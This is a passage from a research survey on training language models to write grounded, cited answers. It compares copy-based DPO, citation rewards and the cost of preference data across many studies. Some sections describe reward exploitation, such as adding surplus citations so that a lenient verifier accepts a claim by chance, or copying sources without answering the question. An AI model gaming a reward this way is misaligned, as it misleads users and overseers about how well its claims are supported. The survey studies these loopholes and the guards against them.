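Rewording can lose important details, such as the restriction on cyclists in the Harwick newspaper. The exact words matter even more in a statute, a contract or a dosage instruction.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared seven systems, ranging from one that returned only extracts to others that rewrote and combined their sources. People rated answers up to 200% more useful as the wording moved further from the sources. But the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%, and checking a citation took up to three times as long. With an exact quotation, a reader only has to check that it has not been taken out of context.

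Some developers therefore deliberately train models to copy. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated six answers for each of 365 questions with passages. Three were ordinary, and three reused the passages heavily, by reordering sentences, joining them with short transitions, or revising a draft until it copied enough. Filtering and ranking the answers produced about five preference pairs per question, which favoured the best high-copying answer. DPO on these pairs raised Llama-3-8B's score to 92.8% on FaithEval, whose passages contradict common knowledge, compared with 80.2% for Context-DPO.

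That comparison favours the copying method, because 241 of the method's 365 training questions came from FaithEval, though not from the part used for testing. Context-DPO was trained on ConFiQA, and it scored higher than the copying method on that test for Llama-3-8B. Strict copying also made the text less fluent. Long and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may repeat biased or incorrect source material word for word.

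Both research teams found that copied text contains fewer unsupported claims, but they differ over what the model is for. A legal assistant that has to report the wording of a rule should copy it, preferably inside quotation marks so that readers can see which words come from the source. An assistant that has to combine five passages into an explanation must be reliable when it writes its own sentences, and a high score earned by copying is weak evidence of that.

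Pham and colleagues note that a plain reward for supported text already produces verbatim text for applications that want it. Their results suggest caution even for those uses. Plain GRPO's copied answers contained far fewer of the expected facts than the original answers, so the model had learned to copy supported text without reliably choosing the part that answered the question.

### Citing many sources to gain support by chance

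A model can also exploit a reward by adding citations. *MedAgent-R1* trains a model with 7 billion parameters to search medical sources, summarise the evidence with citations, and answer a question. For each claim, the reward uses the highest support score among the cited sources, so extra citations can raise that score but never lower it. If the verifier wrongly accepts an irrelevant source 5% of the time and its errors are independent, a claim with eight irrelevant citations passes 34% of the time.

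The guard is a small penalty on searching, which leaves the model with fewer sources to cite. The full reward is

reward = gated correctness + 0.2 · relevance of searches + 0.5 · support − 0.1 · (searches / 8)

If any claim has a support score of 0.7 or below, correctness counts as 0 and support as −0.5. A right answer with three relevant searches and an average support score of 0.9 earns 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.04 = 1.61. The same answer with one unsupported claim earns 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.04 = −0.09.

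Most of the improvement came from rewarding support. After supervised fine-tuning, 16.5% of claims lacked a supporting citation. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised this to 31.8%, while the full reward cut it to 4.7%. From that level, removing the gate alone raised it to 12.8%, removing both the gate and the support term raised it to 28.5%, and removing only the search penalty raised it to 5.8%. The search penalty is weak by design, since each additional search lowers the reward by only 0.0125 and citing a source already found carries no penalty.

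The test has the same loophole as the reward, because it accepts a claim if any one of its citations supports it. Other results make it unlikely that surplus citations explain the whole improvement. The overlap between the model's claims and those that physicians considered necessary rose from 58.7 with the correctness reward to 82.6 with the full reward. When the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with material about other questions, accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the model trained with the full reward and by 5.2 for the model rewarded only for correct answers, so the full-reward model was evidently using what it retrieved. Its wording also stayed almost as far from the sources as after supervised fine-tuning, so it had not simply learned to copy.

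A more direct guard is to score the citations themselves. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write cited research reports, combines citation recall and precision into an F1 score for each claim, so citing sources that contribute nothing should lower the reward.

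## What the preference data cost in each case

Guarding a reward against copying or surplus citations takes extra checks, and a stricter filter discards more answers. Both raise the price of the pairs that remain. For stored preference data, a simple model of that price is:

cost per kept pair = (generation + verification + labelling, per candidate) / yield

total cost = source material + number of pairs × cost per kept pair + audits + training

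Yield here means the number of preference pairs kept per candidate answer. If a candidate costs one cent to write and two cents to verify, and ten candidates produce one kept pair, that pair costs 30 cents. The costs of source material, audits and training are counted separately because they do not rise in proportion to the number of pairs.

The order of the steps also affects the cost, because a simple early filter reduces the number of calls to large models. In Trust-Align, Song and colleagues retrieved 100 passages for each of about 10,000 questions, or roughly a million passages. They ran their 11-billion-parameter verifier only on passages that already contained the wording of an expected answer. But they prepared the chosen answers, many of them with GPT-4, before selecting the rejected ones, so they probably paid for some GPT-4 answers that never entered a pair.

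### VERI-DPO: about 210 checks per pair

The preference data for VERI-DPO, the clinical summary method, took more work because the yield was low. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) kept 1,513 pairs from 17,280 summaries, or one pair for every 11.4 summaries.

The number of claim checks can only be estimated. On the test prompts, the untrained model wrote 1.98 Not Supported claims per summary, which was 10.7% of its claims, so an average summary had about 18.5 claims. If the training summaries had about as many, each kept pair required about 210 checks (11.4 × 18.5), and the whole dataset about 320,000.

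A local model with 8 billion parameters made those checks after learning from claims that clinicians had labelled. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the labels, or 64 minutes for each of the 1,513 pairs, over six times as long as a WebGPT comparison took. The VERI-DPO team did not have to pay for this labour because the labelled dataset already existed, but a team starting from nothing would. The same labels could support a much larger set, and across 20,000 pairs the labelling time would average about five minutes per pair.

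### The cases side by side

The table applies the same headings to every case. EvidenceRL and Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC) train online, so they have no stored pairs.

| Case | Source material | Judge | Candidates | Pairs kept | Other models or services | Gap in the cost figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Reddit questions, 6,209 human demonstrations | 56 contractors | Two answers per comparison | 21,548 | Bing | Hourly pay |
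| GopherCite | Google and Reddit questions, fact-checking claims | Pool of 113 raters, plus existing labels | Two answers per comparison | 33,242 | Search engine | Hourly pay |
| Ando and Harada | 6,000 Wikipedia sentences | 402 annotators | 3,000 pairs | 2,596 | None | Only one judgement per pair |
| APO | 27,103 questions, 6,330 curated examples | The prompt that plants the error | About 261,000 sentences | 95,263 | Self-RAG verifier | Cost at larger scale |
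| Trust-Align | 10,000 questions with reference answers | Rules and a verifier | 69,503 responses | 19,000 | GPT-4, Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-4 charges |
| Context-DPO | 30,295 Wikidata facts | A program | 18,000 questions | At most 18,000 | GPT-4 | Number of pairs used |
| VERI-DPO | 72 patients' records, 9,217 labelled claims | Verifier with 8 billion parameters | 17,280 summaries | 1,513 | GPT-4o, for testing only | Number of claim checks |
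| LegalRewardBench | 100 expert questions | GPT-OSS-120B | 2,400 answers | 1,220 | Four answering models, three more judges, one rewriter | Rewriting the validation pairs |
| HalluGuard | 250,000 web pages | Two large models | 86,024 claims | 75,360 | Two Qwen3 models | Computing used to generate the data |
| EvidenceRL | 3,700 patients' records | Entailment model and a matching program | About 59,000 answers | None stored | None | No price per pair |
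| ASC | 3,689 questions | MiniCheck-7B | New answers throughout training | None stored | Gemma-4-31B, for testing only | No price per pair |

Methods that rely on a model's own mistakes discard the most text. VERI-DPO used 11.4 summaries per pair, and Trust-Align used 3.7 responses. fDPO, the offline baseline in the EvidenceRL study, needed about 13 answers per pair. HalluGuard turned 88% of its generated claims into pairs because its design fixed in advance which claims would be false and which model's verdict would be preferred.

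APO wastes little for the same reason. Its model generated about 261,000 chosen and rejected sentences, or 2.7 for each pair in the paper's count, and all of them were kept. The quality of the data suffers, though, because nobody checked whether the chosen sentences were supported. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not explore whether the method would be affordable on larger datasets.

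LegalRewardBench reused each answer in up to three comparisons, so it needed only two answers per kept pair. But Franzone and colleagues made a separate call for each of the four qualities they judged, so one judge required up to 9,600 calls, or about eight per kept pair, not counting the three extra judges.

### What 20,000 pairs would cost

The estimates below convert these counts into money for a developer who wants 20,000 pairs. The estimates for human annotation assume that general annotators cost $20 an hour and experts $100. These rates are round numbers, not market prices, and those estimates are proportional to them.

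The working times come from the earlier cases. A WebGPT comparison took ten minutes. The clinicians behind VERI-DPO's labels made about 40,000 judgements in 1,618 hours, or 2.4 minutes each. At that rate, checking every claim in two summaries of 18.5 claims each would take about 90 minutes.

The model prices date from 2025. *FaithLens* reports a cost of $15.30 for 1,200 checks with GPT-5.2 and $0.10 with its own small verifier. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports spending $77.83 to generate 29,000 validated examples with false passages.

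| Who or what makes the judgement | Work for 20,000 pairs | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| General annotators, one judgement per pair | 3,300 hours | $67,000 |
| General annotators, three judgements per pair | 10,000 hours | $200,000 |
| Experts, one quick comparison per pair | 3,300 hours | $330,000 |
| Experts, every claim in two long summaries | 30,000 hours | $3 million |
| GPT-5.2, at VERI-DPO's yield | 4.2 million checks | $54,000 |
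| Small verifier, at VERI-DPO's yield | 4.2 million checks | $350 |
| Altered passages written by GPT-4o | 20,000 examples | $54 |

The human rows assume that every comparison yields a usable pair. If 87% of annotators' work were kept, as in Ando and Harada's study, those costs would rise by about 15%. The verifier rows leave out the cost of writing 228,000 summaries. VERI-DPO's checks might also cost more than those in *FaithLens*, because they used up to 50 extracts from a patient's record. The cheapest row is for data made by a program, which can swap one fact for another and label the result immediately, but this method doesn't find the unsupported claims that a model makes in ordinary use.

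GPT-5.2 is not much cheaper than a single general annotator in this comparison, because it makes 210 small judgements per pair while the annotator makes one overall judgement. Getting more pairs from the same number of summaries therefore matters as much as a low price per call. If VERI-DPO needed only four summaries per pair, the GPT-5.2 cost would fall to about $19,000.

Developers can also combine the two verifiers. The small one could check every claim for $350, and GPT-5.2 could review the 10% it is least certain about for about $5,400. This would miss cases in which the small verifier is confidently wrong, so people would still need to audit a random sample.

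Audits are cheap compared with full labelling because their cost depends on the precision wanted and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. If 10% of the pairs had the wrong label, a random sample of 100 pairs would estimate that rate to within about six percentage points, and 400 pairs to within about three. At ten minutes each, 400 pairs take 67 hours, which costs $1,300 for general annotators or $6,700 for experts. To reveal disagreements, two people would have to judge each pair, which would double the cost.

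Training itself can be a minor expense. HalluGuard was trained for 16 hours on one H100 GPU, which would cost about $48 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

### Large general collections

The grounding sets are tiny compared with general preference datasets. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after curation, about 270 times as many as in APO's set and 21,000 times as many as in LegalRewardBench. They used the curated set to train reward models for areas ranging from mathematics to safety, so it had to cover far more than a grounding dataset does.

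In tests on an early version of Skywork's data with 16 million pairs, training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model. With curated data, scores kept rising as the set grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.8% of the curated mixture, or about 290,000 pairs, outscored the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Those 290,000 pairs are still three times the size of APO's set.

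The team first curated about a million pairs over eight rounds. People verified some labels, and language models produced others after seeing similar examples that people had judged. The team then trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong, and looked for more like them. For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the team kept a pair without further labelling if the current reward model agreed with the existing label, and used language models only when the two disagreed.

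In ablations on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over their unaided judgements.

How the annotators worked mattered just as much. Preferences from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had guidance on what to look for, and to 3.2 when they followed the full protocol, with search engines and other tools. Annotators had to use a search engine whenever a task involved checking facts. Quick votes saved time but lost most of the benefit. The same could happen with grounding, where a careful judgement always means reading the source.

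Additional preference pairs may also help more when they concern grounding than when they concern general preferences. Liu and colleagues cite concurrent research in which reward models kept improving with more data on objective preferences but not on subjective ones. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is closer to an objective preference, but annotators disagree often enough that the comparison is loose.

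### Quality of the chosen answer

A controlled study of DPO suggests that money is best spent on the chosen answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, collected five answers to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of these answers and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval.

Using 41,633 prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset, researchers first kept the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the chosen answer. As the chosen answer improved from the second-worst to the best, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they instead kept the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected answer, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. Widening the quality gap between the two answers without changing the chosen ones raised the win rate by only 0.8 to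 1.4 points, while using better chosen answers with a similar gap raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

In one setting, the rejected answers made little difference. Pan and colleagues kept the best answers as the chosen ones and had the model write new rejected answers during training. The model scored 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the chosen answers alone.

The grounding results look quite different. In VERI-DPO, DPO did far more than SFT on the chosen summaries. A formula from the same DPO study helps to explain why. Let P⁺(y | x) and P⁻(y | x) be the probabilities of answer y among the chosen and rejected answers. If the data consist of independent draws from these two distributions, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

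π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · ( P⁺(y | x) / P⁻(y | x) )^(1/β)

Suppose the model's original answers about the Harwick footbridge mention steel cables 25% of the time, the chosen answers 10% and the rejected answers 40%, and the answers are otherwise alike. A model that imitated the chosen answers perfectly would mention the cables 10% of the time. Under the DPO formula, the rate would fall to 5.3% with β = 1 and 0.9% with β = 0.5. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the contrast between chosen and rejected answers can make a fault rarer than it is in the chosen answers.

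In a general chat dataset, the best answer may come from a stronger model, so the model being trained can learn much from imitating that answer alone. In VERI-DPO, the model being trained wrote both summaries, so it had little to learn from imitating either one, and most of the information was in the difference between them. Rejected answers in a grounding dataset can probably be of ordinary quality, as long as they contain the unsupported claims that training is meant to remove. VERI-DPO's random pairs did not consistently differ in this way, and training on them barely helped.

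### Number and variety of pairs

*Evaluating Design Choices in Verifiable Generation with Open-source Models* (Cao and Wang, 2025) directly tested how variety in the data affects citations, with the number of outputs held fixed. Every version of the data had eight outputs for each of 4,000 prompts, or 32,000 in all. One version had eight different texts per prompt, each with one set of citations. Another had one text per prompt with eight sets of citations, and two more lay in between. Each output was used in only one pair, so a version could supply at most 16,000 pairs.

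DPO worked best with a moderate variety of texts. Pairs that differ only in their citations can't teach a model which claims to make, and pairs of very different texts teach citation less precisely. Cao and Wang scored the outputs automatically and compared the four versions only on Llama-3.1-8B because of how much computation it took. With the same 32,000 samples, DPO also consistently beat further SFT that trained on the highest-scoring outputs.

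Direct tests of dataset size are rarer, and their results conflict. FRONT was still improving at 8,000 examples, the largest number tested. But A3's results levelled off at about 9,000 preference pairs, WebGPT's reward model improved little when the number of comparisons doubled, and Trust-Align often did better with only the more severe half of its pairs. Song and colleagues explain that recombining the same passages produces many examples but little new information, so the variety of documents limits what further pairs can add.

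Comparing the total number of pairs across projects is of little use. APO has 63 times as many pairs as VERI-DPO, but its pairs concern single sentences, while VERI-DPO's concern whole summaries. A pair of long summaries can contain dozens of claims. The projects also used different tasks and tests, and none varied the number of pairs over the full range from 1,000 to 100,000 while holding quality constant.

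### Remaking pairs for a new model

A developer who changes models may have to buy part of the data again, because the mistakes recorded in it may not match those the new model makes. In mathematics, *3D-Properties* (2024) reported scores 3.2 to 4.3 points higher when the model being trained wrote both answers in each pair than when it wrote only the rejected answer and the chosen one came from the dataset's own solutions.

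It may be enough to replace only some of the pairs with ones whose rejected answers come from the model being trained. When Pan and colleagues added 10% of such pairs, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. When the chosen answers were poor, adding 10% raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. With higher-quality chosen answers, adding 10% also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, from 58.6 to 56.7. General preference scores are therefore an incomplete guide to grounding.

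Replacing 10% of a 20,000-pair set at VERI-DPO's yield would take about 23,000 new summaries and 420,000 checks. At 2025 prices, the checks would cost about $5,400 with GPT-5.2 or $35 with the small verifier, not including the cost of writing the summaries. Human judges would need about 330 hours to make 2,000 new comparisons.

### Verifier calls in online training

Online training always uses fresh answers, but it has to repeat verification in every run. EvidenceRL scored about 59,000 answers to train one model. If a patient's record supplies six pieces of evidence, comparing three diagnoses with each piece takes 18 checks per answer, or about a million per run. A small local model makes this affordable. At the GPT-5.2 price given in *FaithLens*, a million checks would cost about $13,000.

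Stored data spread the cost of checking over many experiments. VERI-DPO trained its main model and 12 ablation models from one pool of summaries, so the estimated 320,000 checks came to about 25,000 per model. If each of the 13 models had needed a million online checks, the total would have been 13 million. A developer who expects to try many settings therefore has a financial reason to start with stored pairs and leave online training until later.

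### Privacy, licences and stronger models

Some data are hard to obtain even when the labels are free. VERI-DPO's summaries come from hospital records held by PhysioNet, a medical research repository whose users must obtain credentials and accept conditions. Liu and colleagues can share their prompts, settings and analysis scripts where permitted, but those conditions still govern any text derived from the records. Another hospital would also have to keep its own records secure, which favours a verifier that runs on local machines over a company's online service.

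Licences also restrict the supply of public data. The Skywork team used only sources whose licences and terms allowed such use, and had to track those terms across more than 40 collections. Li and colleagues promised to release only the data they were authorised to share, and listed copyright among the unresolved problems with systems that cite sources. A legal or medical publisher may let a model read its text to answer a question but not let anyone redistribute that text in a training set.

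Many of the low prices also depend on a more capable model that someone else paid to develop. GPT-4 wrote Trust-Align's prose answers and ConFiQA's passages, and models with up to 123 billion parameters produced and filtered HalluGuard's data. If a provider withdraws such a model or changes its terms, the method may no longer give the same result. LegalRewardBench is safer because its answering models and main judge have downloadable weights. It still costs more to run than its 100 original questions suggest, since one of the answering models has 744 billion parameters.

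### What model developers have disclosed

Among the cases here, the most detailed accounts from developers of leading models are also the oldest. OpenAI published the number of demonstrations and comparisons it collected for WebGPT, the average time each took and how it selected contractors. DeepMind published similar details for GopherCite, including how it screened raters and how many comparisons it built from existing labels. Neither gave an hourly wage, so we can't calculate the exact cost.

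The FACTS papers explain how Google tests whether models keep to a document, but they do not describe the data used to train Gemini to do so. Skywork AI has described its sources and curation in detail, though for general reward models. The sets in the table therefore show what research teams have achieved with 1,000 to 100,000 pairs, but not how many grounding pairs or hours of expert checking went into the commercial models of 2026.
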